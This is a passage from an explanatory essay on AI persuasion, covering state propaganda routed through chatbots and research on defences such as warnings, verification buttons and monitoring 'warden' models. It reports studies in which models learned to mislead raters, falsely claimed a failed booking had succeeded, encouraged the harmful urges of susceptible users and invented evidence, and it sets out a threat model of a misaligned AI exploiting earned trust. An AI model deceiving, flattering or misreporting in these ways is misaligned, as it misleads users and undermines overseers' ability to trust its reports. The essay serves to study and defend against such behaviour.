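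Propagandists could also keep asking a chatbot the same question until they got the answer they wanted. If a chatbot has a 5% chance of being wrong each time, independently, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to post as a screenshot. In practice, chatbots often repeat the same answer, but a propagandist can reword the question or fake the screenshot. Readers can't tell how many answers the propagandist discarded.

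These tactics would be easy to use, but the cases above look like ordinary political arguments and show no sign of an organised campaign. Most of Grok's replies also reach very few people. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views. Those view counts don't include screenshots, which can reach many more people.

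### Experts and institutes that don't exist

The experiments on source labels suggest that a human expert is usually at least as persuasive as an AI, so a propagandist may prefer to hide the AI and present a human expert. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed "expert community" based in Israel.

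The institute's website listed famous thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from other publications, some with the wrong author's name. Kate Hooper and two other researchers at the Migration Policy Institute wrote one article on migration. The website attributed it to Kate Howell, a real Australian professor of food chemistry, and used Howell's photograph.

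The copied articles made the website look scholarly, which could make its political material more credible. That material included hostile reports on countries such as France and Germany, and a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably. An index may look more objective than an editorial, but its designers can choose what to measure and how to weight each measure.

ChatGPT played a limited part in this. People in Russia used it to write social media posts and comments promoting the institute, and told it to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI says its models did not write the website's articles. Some of those read like machine translations, including one that called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after a Slavic word for traffic light. The operators could have built the institute without a chatbot, but promoting it in fluent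 English would have taken them more work.

Few people seem to have noticed the operation. Typical posts got few views and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI concluded that the operation mattered more for the credible-looking institution it had built than for the audience it had reached so far. OpenAI has an interest in publicising the misuse it stops, but if it were exaggerating the threat, it would probably have given a higher estimate of the operation's reach.

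A fake organisation can also gain credibility from a chatbot that repeats its claims. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* describes a test in which the British think tank Demos asked five LLMs about 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded this fake human rights organisation in 2021. In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

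One model, GPT-4.1 mini, cited the foundation as evidence that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat. OpenAI responded that it had since retired the model, which was available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Current chatbots may well do better. Still, the test suggests how a fake institute's claims could reach people who would never visit its website, through a chatbot they trust more than they would trust the institute.

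### Why haven't campaigns seen the same effects?

Tadepalli found no evidence that campaigns or intelligence agencies were using AI persuasion with visible results, despite its large effects in experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part, since campaigns also have to get people's attention and many of the people they reach will already have firm opinions.

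An outsider who plants stories has even more to overcome. Suppose that in a country with ten million adults, 5% ask a chatbot about a particular politician, and 2% of those ask a question close enough to a planted story to bring it up. If the chatbot repeats the story to a third of these 10,000 people, and a fifth of those who hear it are convinced, the story persuades about 670 people. If all ten million adults heard it, as every participant in an experiment would, it would persuade two million. The repetition rate is close to NewsGuard's figure for Pravda, but the other numbers are invented.

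In most experiments, nobody else responds to the AI's arguments. In an election, people also hear from opponents, journalists and friends, and rival campaigns can use the same models. Two equally persuasive chatbots arguing for opposite sides may leave opinion roughly where it was. Opposing arguments help less when a false story is so obscure that nobody has rebutted it.

AI makes persuasion cheaper. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. That gain would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that influences an election.

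Influence that nobody notices may also barely show up in the usual statistics. CheckFirst's *Noise Without Effect* (2026) describes Russian operations that impersonated newsrooms to spread false claims about Armenia's prime minister on X, where investigators can at least see the posts. A successful attempt to influence chatbots might produce no popular posts. A journalist might repeat a figure from a fake index without knowing its source, or people who had asked a chatbot about a politician might be slightly more likely to believe an invented scandal.

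Researchers could look for such effects by surveying people about specific planted claims and comparing those who had asked a chatbot about the subject with similar people who hadn't. AI companies could also publish how often their chatbots cite known propaganda sites in answers to real users. Until someone collects this evidence, a lack of visible success is a reason to doubt that these operations have had large effects, but it can't rule out small ones. The operators presumably want their employers to believe that the operations are succeeding unnoticed, but a lack of visible success isn't evidence of that either.

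## Could a misaligned AI use its reputation for competence?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It could mislead people without anybody wanting it to, unlike a slanted chatbot or a planted news story, which has a person behind it who wants to mislead. If the AI also had a reputation for being right, people might follow its advice against their own interests.

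Nobody has documented an AI deliberately earning people's trust in order to exploit it later. But in several experiments, training accidentally made models more misleading, and some chatbot users already trust the AI's judgment more than their own.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument has five steps:

1. An AI system has an aim that its users don't share.
2. It needs people to act, for example by approving a budget or dismissing an official.
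3. Those people can't check its claims.
4. They defer to it because it is usually right.
5. It can therefore steer their decisions on the few occasions that matter to its aim.

An "aim" here means only that the system's behaviour reliably pushes towards some result, whether or not the system is conscious of it.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state spends $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely claims that one of the politician's longtime advisers is secretly disloyal. A colleague's remarks and a think tank's report, both shaped by the same AI, seem to confirm the claim, and the politician has no particular reason to doubt it.

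According to the essay, a politician who has done well by believing an AI has little reason to suspect a lie that looks like the rest of its advice. The essay argues that people wrongly picture AI persuasion as a sales pitch, which would put them on their guard. It says an AI would only need to make people accept claims slightly stranger than those they normally believe, not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

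An AI that already controls bank accounts or software may not need to persuade anyone. Persuasion matters most where people make the final decision, so safeguards that stop an AI from acting alone make its influence over those people more important.

The argument also gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. Suppose a reviewer and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question and make mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and the table shows the chance that it is the AI.

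| AI's accuracy | Reviewer is right 70% of the time | Reviewer is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 79% | 86% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |

A reviewer who disagrees with a very accurate AI should usually conclude that the mistake is their own, especially on harder questions, where the reviewer is less accurate. But the table assumes that all the AI's errors are honest. If the better reviewer allows a 30% chance that the most accurate AI is lying about this particular question, the probability that the reviewer is wrong drops from 98% to 49%. The AI's past accuracy does little to establish the chance that it is lying, because an adviser might be honest only when people can check its answers.

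### Learning to sound right

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both equally.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested the effect on small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

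| Task and source of the ratings | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ratings model built from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. The reading models learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

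This is weaker evidence than it first seemed that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that, during training, the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The ratings model never saw the passages. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

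Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment that used general preferences, this time with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher ratings at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, that problem still did not appear, although accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that the original result was fragile. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, whose training had also cut off about a third of the problems.

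The original paper's first author defended the missing passages by saying that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. That doesn't justify the claim about ordinary training, since a competent developer would try to give the model and its raters enough information. The human evaluations still suggest what can happen when raters can't tell whether answers are correct. If AI starts answering questions that no available rater can check, developers might face that situation without having made a mistake.

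### Learning from users' approval

The critics don't dispute the general risk. They accept that optimising for feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has already encouraged deployed systems to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, had helped study this in simulation.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to look competent by saying that the booking had succeeded.

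In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs, and some gave better ratings when the model encouraged those urges. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model learned to discourage users from travelling rather than lie to them.

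The simulated users were LLMs, and the descriptions of the susceptible ones mostly hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared without those hints. Real users might give such ratings less consistently, which would make the targeting harder for a model to learn.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory in which OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Such flattery is an unintended influence on users, which is very different from a model using them to pursue an aim.

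These early results came from models that are now far behind the best. Newer work has trained later, though still small, models directly to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. One model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and another played the juror. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt rose over three rounds.

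When a juror started with a 10% belief in the defendant's guilt, one AI prosecutor raised that belief by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after it. The prosecutor also went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six. Training on trials made the models invent more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, too. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the training reward didn't distinguish logical argument from fabrication.

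Some of the invented claims seem to have been hallucinations, which the models failed to identify as false when questioned separately. They got worse at this as training continued. A system can therefore become more misleading without a hidden plan, and asking it whether its claims are true won't necessarily expose the problem. Wei and colleagues tested persuasion only on AI jurors, so their experiment doesn't show how many people would have believed the invented claims.

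### What happens when professionals push back?

People who doubt an AI's answer often ask it to justify the answer. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's work this way. Their task was to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers, who included Kate Kellogg of MIT, logged 4,339 prompts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, presumably a wider group that included the 72.

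GPT-4 responded to consultants' first questions with more statistics and detail to support its original conclusion. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it combined claims about its credibility with logical arguments and friendly appeals to their partnership. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing".

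Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the business case may have had no correct answer. A consultant who defended a reasonable recommendation against repeated questions wouldn't necessarily be manipulating anyone. The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 argued than of how often it talked professionals into mistakes. There is also no sign that GPT-4 had an aim of its own when it recommended one clothing brand over another. The researchers attribute its behaviour to training that made it engaging.

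Other models have the opposite fault. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that treated a request to reconsider as evidence that its first answer was wrong. Such a model may abandon a correct answer because a mistaken person questioned it. According to the paper, an observer can't tell whether the model gave in or corrected a real mistake.

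Both faults make challenging a model a poor way to check its answers. Suppose a model stands by 90% of its right answers when challenged, and 80% of its wrong ones. A user who was 70% sure of an answer should be only about 72% sure after the model defends it. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, learned just as little by asking ChatGPT whether the case it had invented was real. When the consultants challenged the model, it also gave them additional persuasive material for the answer they were trying to check.

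### Users who defer openly

To find out how often people hand their judgment to a chatbot, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One of their categories, "authority projection", covers users who treat the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

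| Level | Typical statement by a user | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | "you're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | "you know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

The severe level was, oddly, more common than the moderate one. The figures are rough because some of these conversations involved role play, and the classifier also wrongly flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". At 100 million conversations a day, an illustrative figure from Sharma and colleagues, a rate of 1 in 3,900 would mean about 26,000 severe cases daily.

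These rates are a poor measure of ordinary deference. The study measured how often people express deference, which is probably much rarer than deference itself, because a person who follows a tax answer without comment leaves no sign of having deferred. Some people who call Claude the expert may also be right, and may still check what it says.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who had adopted a distorted belief and seemed to act on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. They found this in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Among conversations with at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, signs of actual distortion were more common when the user treated Claude as an authority. Deference may have made these users easier to mislead, but people in a crisis might also be more likely both to defer and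 to act rashly.

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and it rarely fabricated anything outright. Anthropic says that users gave up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along without pushing them in a particular direction. This is evidence that users show the deference a misaligned AI would need, but there is no evidence here that Claude had a misaligned aim.

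A developer who trained a model on users' ratings could reward it for misleading people, much as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who regretted sending a message Claude had written tended to rate the conversation poorly, but those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated theirs favourably.

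### From one person to an institution

Convincing a politician that an adviser is disloyal doesn't give an AI control of a government, because other officials, courts, journalists and the adviser can object. Suppose a decision needs the approval of three officials, and an AI has a 30% chance of convincing each of them. If they judge independently, the chance of convincing all three is 2.7%. If they all rely on the same summary from the AI and always reach the same conclusion, the chance is 30%.

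An institution's protection therefore depends on its members getting information from separate sources. The essay about the politician warns that governments are adopting AI quickly, and cites a January 2026 announcement that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Using two companies' models is safer than using one if officials compare the answers.

A rival AI could expose a lie, but only if it had access to the relevant facts and was not pursuing an aim that the lie served. According to the essay, exposing the lie would probably not be enough even then, because the politician might side with the more familiar AI, stop trusting both, or dismiss the contradiction as a routine error. Politicians who distrusted AI altogether might lose to competitors who worked faster by trusting it.

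This reply seems too pessimistic about the essay's own example. An adviser accused of disloyalty has good reason to demand the evidence and have somebody else examine it. Misleading advice is harder to catch when it has no obvious victim. If an AI leaves a good option off a list, for example, nobody knows that there is anything to contradict.

People may also be harder to persuade than the argument assumes. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, Moody notes that participants in those experiments gave the conversation an average of 14 minutes, which may be more than most people give to opposing views in daily life. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert arguments changed hardly anyone's mind. But an official who asks an AI which contractor to hire has already given it their attention and may have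 no view to defend.

### Would an AI wait for its moment?

A system that builds trust in order to exploit it has to give up small gains now for a larger one later. Some human players did this in Ettinger and Jehiel's game. The training experiments provide little evidence that models learn to do it. Williams and colleagues rewarded models over as many as ten steps, but saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training, so better methods might give a different result.

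A misaligned system may not need to build trust deliberately. Developers train AI to be useful, and people come to trust a system that does useful work, whatever else it might do. Its good behaviour would look the same whether or not it was going to mislead people later. The lack of documented cases is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the danger had visible early stages. It is still somewhat reassuring, because the first attempts might well be clumsy, and people would probably notice a clumsy attempt.

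A model that lies more often to people who trust it may be exploiting its reputation for competence. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested models that had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. DeepSeek-V4-Pro deceived often, while Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived much less than when it was instructed to. The models didn't appear to save their lies for trusting listeners, since the other party's initial trust had little effect on how often they lied. But their lies were much more likely to succeed when that trust was high.

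## What helps people resist a persuasive AI that seems expert?

A useful defence against a misleading AI has to improve discernment, which means it lowers belief in false claims more than in true ones. A misleading AI is most persuasive to people who trust it, but people who distrust everything a chatbot says also lose its true answers, which are most of what a good chatbot gives them. Few experiments have tested whether a measure improves discernment. Most show people only misleading material, so a measure that makes them reject everything looks like a success.

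### What lower trust costs

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 90 of them true, and a user believes 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. A warning then lowers both figures to 60%. The user now believes two fewer false claims but also 18 fewer true ones. An experiment that tested only the false claims would show only that the warning cut false beliefs by a quarter. If 80 of the 100 claims were false, the same warning would prevent 16 false beliefs and only four true ones, so general distrust makes sense for a source that usually misleads.

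Distrust also helps people tell true claims from false ones if they already know something about the subject. In the model from the first section, suppose that before hearing from the AI, a user gives true claims a 60% chance of being true and false ones a 30% chance. If the AI asserts them all and *c* (perceived competence) is 0.9, belief rises to 94% for the true claims and 80% for the false ones. If *c* is 0.5, the figures are 80% and 53%. The gap roughly doubles because the user's own knowledge counts for more. For a user who starts at 30% on every claim, the same drop in *c* lowers belief in true and false claims alike from 80% to 53%, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

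In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six difficult questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three of them. People who trusted chatbots more did better when this one was right and worse when it was wrong, and their trust made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. Familiarity with AI looked more useful, because people who rated themselves more familiar with it did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right. These are correlations, so they can't establish that teaching people about AI would have the same effect.

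### Disclaimers and displayed uncertainty

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. In an online experiment in Germany, 508 people imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a chatbot's answers. Some also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Over half the participants failed a check on whether they remembered reading about the data sources, but excluding them didn't change the result.

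All the information in that experiment was correct, so a disclaimer that made it seem less credible would have done harm. The result suggests that people overlook or discount generic notices, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a notice beside a false answer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used both good and bad advice, so their experiment better tests whether people can tell the two apart. They asked 400 Americans to answer two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group got plain advice. For the others, the researchers added a reminder to verify the advice, highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high, or removed the final answer so that participants had to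 work it out from the reasoning.

On the logic questions, the reminder improved discernment, the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. Highlighting and removing the answer both helped people resist bad advice, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often, although that drop was not statistically significant. On the jars, none of the three measures improved discernment. With three measures tested on two tasks, the single improvement in discernment could easily be due to chance. Removing the answer also made participants spend significantly longer on the advice.

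None of the measures significantly changed participants' final accuracy, even though there was plenty of room to improve. Participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% with the model's advice. They would have scored 62.1% if they had always known whether to trust themselves or the model.

Highlighting may have failed because it marked uncertainty about words rather than claims. The researchers used strong red for words the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pink for other words below about 61%. A model can give a word a low probability because several synonyms would do equally well, and it can give the next word a high probability even when the sentence is false. Steyvers and colleagues had more success with wording that matched the model's confidence in its whole answer.

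*Is That Clear?* (2026) describes earlier research which found that people rely less on an AI's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". This helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the AI hedges more often on the wrong ones, so indiscriminate hedging is unlikely to help. The same paper describes evidence that explanations can make people accept both correct and incorrect advice, whereas sources can help them reject incorrect answers.

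### Warnings before and during a conversation

A warning that an AI may be trying to persuade people is more specific than a notice that it makes mistakes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 then tried to change participants' views on political subjects such as housing.

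The warning reduced persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), a modest absolute reduction of about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Without a warning, views shifted by an average of 8.4 points, but that estimate is very imprecise and weights the topics differently, so dividing 2 by 8.4 wouldn't give a reliable percentage reduction. Also telling people which side the AI would take had no significant additional effect.

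General trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. Participants apparently became warier of this conversation without turning against AI as a whole. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the warning helped them distinguish sound arguments from misleading ones. The AI always argued for one side of a question on which both sides had reasonable arguments, and the experiments didn't test whether the same warning would make people reject accurate medical advice or a sound correction of a conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand say future research should test the warning's effect on beneficial persuasion.

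Warnings don't always work. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people that the writing suggestions were biased did not reduce the suggestions' influence. Perhaps a warning helps less when people are thinking about their own essay than when they are weighing what a source tells them.

Another approach, inoculation or prebunking, teaches people about specific manipulation tactics before they encounter them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. But it also cites five studies in which training against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the tactic but didn't help them tell true from false unless they were also prompted to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from static material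 such as social media posts, whereas in a conversation, manipulation may come between several helpful answers.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore compared advance briefings with live alerts. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with GPT-4o, which was instructed to use a manipulative tactic at ten points. It flattered them, favoured a brand, claimed to have had human experiences, slipped in topics they hadn't raised, or encouraged something harmful. For some participants, a separate AI model monitored the chat, and a cartoon dog barked when the model detected manipulation.

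| Help participants received | Share of manipulative suggestions they followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Live alert they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alert had a statistically significant effect. But each group had just 30 people, and the briefings fell only slightly short of significance, so they may still work. The experiment also doesn't show that a dismissable alert is better than one that requires a reply, since the difference between those groups could be due to chance.

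One of the choices came close to testing whether participants could tell good advice from bad. GPT-4o promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative, and participants could look up both. Half of those without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable alerts. Many of the other suggestions were not clearly bad, and the figures in the table cover only manipulative ones, so we can't tell from them whether the alerts also discouraged people from following good advice.

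The alerts may have made some people more hesitant in general. Two findings suggest this. About four of the 13 or so alerts each person saw came at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation. The alerts also didn't make people any better at identifying manipulative messages, and 80% of all participants never flagged one. With longer use, people might also start to ignore alerts that were often wrong.

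### Learning how an AI learns

Understanding how AI works might protect people for longer than a warning does. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a roughly 15-minute tutorial in which people act as an LLM in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, then choose between answers to earn a higher reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The examples also cover stereotypes, manipulation and emotional appeals. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

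The 274 participants then talked to GPT-4o, which either asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them without giving a specific cause, or recommended hotels while prioritizing some as "Featured". Across all three situations, the LLMimic tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.045). If the AI persuaded 50% of people who had watched the video, it would persuade about 37% of those who had done the tutorial. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true effect could be large or almost zero.

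Persuasion fell for the charity and the hotels as well as for the malicious request. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial appears to build general resistance, which could reduce the benefits of well-meant persuasion. They also see some signs of discernment, because among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 versus $63) and less in response to the malicious request ($43 versus $61).

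This is weak evidence of discernment. The tutorial affected who agreed to pay, so the people who agreed may have differed between groups in generosity or gullibility. Participants also knew the payments weren't real. Whether people agreed to pay at all is a better measure because it includes everyone, and by that measure the tutorial reduced persuasion for both good and bad causes.

The tutorial raised participants' ratings of their own AI literacy, but this didn't explain why they were harder to persuade. Trust in AI didn't explain it either, because it fell by similar amounts in both groups. The tutorial's examples of manipulation may have worked like Orchinik and Rand's warning, which takes less than a minute to read. An experiment comparing the tutorial with the warning could show whether the extra 14 minutes are worthwhile.

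### Answering before the AI does

People who see an AI's answer first may never form one of their own. Some systems therefore use cognitive forcing, which makes users stop and think, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to research reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance more dependably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But three forcing measures did not reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations in a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients.

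Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is not enough on its own to keep people from being misled. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered every question first, yet many gave up confident, correct answers when an AI with a good record disagreed. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment also answered first and still followed a lot of bad advice. Neither study included a group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so we can't tell how much answering first helped.

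People who answer a question themselves before seeing the AI's answer can notice when the two disagree, but they still have to work out which is right. Answering first helps them judge the AI's answer only as far as they know something about the question. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis may notice that the AI has overlooked a symptom, whereas someone guessing about an obscure tax rule gains very little. People who become attached to their first answer may also reject good advice. Answering first also takes time on every question, including those the AI would have got right.

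Questions that direct attention to the AI's reasoning may help more than commitment. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to think through an LLM's answer. It also notes that users tend to give lower ratings to systems that make them deliberate, even when those systems reduce over-reliance. A company that chose its chatbot's features by user satisfaction would probably drop features that make users deliberate.

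### Checking the answer

Checking a claim can help people judge whether it is true even if they know nothing about the subject, because it gives them evidence about that claim. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied whether a checking tool could counteract a chatbot's friendly manner. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person picked a question from a list and received a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

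Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The conversational style seemed to work by making people less inclined to assume that machines lack human judgment. *The Decision to Verify* similarly found that when a chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm than if it was neutral. A chatbot can therefore gain credibility by seeming less like a machine, as well as by seeming more expert.

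Liao and Sundar randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the assistant:

- one with no means of checking
- one with a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- one with a button that people had to click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- one with the same kind of button, which they could ignore

People became more sceptical of the answer only if they clicked a button; seeing an icon wasn't enough. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

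People who choose to click may already be more sceptical, so the version that required a click is better evidence that checking itself helps. But every answer in the experiment was false, so it doesn't show how checking affects belief in true claims. A tool that reported the evidence accurately should support true claims, much as ground-truth feedback lets people recognise an adviser who has been right. However, if people took the button itself as a sign that something was wrong, they might doubt true claims too.

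An optional tool can help only the people who use it. In *The Decision to Verify*, a browser extension recorded which pages people opened. Although a web search was one click away, 63 of the 199 participants never consulted a source other than AI, while 82 consulted one for all six questions. Whether they checked depended almost entirely on the person rather than the question. They were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and people who always check waste effort on correct answers.

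Checking more websites was not associated with greater accuracy, either. The researchers had chosen questions on which many sources were incomplete or conflicting, so this result may understate how much searching helps with ordinary facts.

People can notice when an AI contradicts itself without leaving the chat. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in nine of the 13 cases where its first answer was wrong. One participant rejected ChatGPT's answer after noticing that it was inconsistent on simple questions. Another inconsistent response included the claims that Paris had hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo and that both cities had hosted twice. A contradiction is better evidence of error than a hesitant tone, because at least one of the two statements must be false. But a consistent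 answer can still be wrong, and a capable, deliberately misleading AI will probably avoid contradicting itself.

### Asking a second AI

Many people check one chatbot against another. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who consulted more AI sources gave more accurate answers overall, but the association was clear only when the original chatbot was right and was not significant when it was wrong. Two chatbots that search the same web pages can make the same mistake, and their agreement may then look like independent confirmation.

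A second AI may be more useful for detecting manipulation than for giving another answer. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", an AI that reads the conversation and privately advises the user when it detects signs of manipulation, but can't block anything. The 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present, and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. The AI helping them was honest in two of the decisions and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as selling them a fund with a high fee.

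The warden reduced the success rate of assistants with hidden goals from 65.4% to 30.4%, and that of honest assistants by 8.6 percentage points. This is among the clearest evidence that any of these measures improves discernment, because the experiment included both kinds of assistant and the warden hindered the dishonest ones far more.

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. If every decision matters equally, the 35-point gain outweighs the 8.6-point loss only when more than about one assistant in five has a hidden goal. If one in 100 does, then over 10,000 decisions the warden would prevent 35 bad ones and lead people to reject good advice about 850 times. This calculation somewhat understates the warden's value, because some of the decisions counted as losses were sensible compromises, such as uploading a single file instead of giving access to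 a whole folder, and because a bad decision can do far more harm than a missed opportunity. Still, a warden seems better suited to large purchases or unfamiliar chatbots than to every question.

When people were hiring, the warden often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation, and its protective effect there was not statistically significant. It also sometimes treated an honest preference for the highest expected return as suspicious when people were investing.

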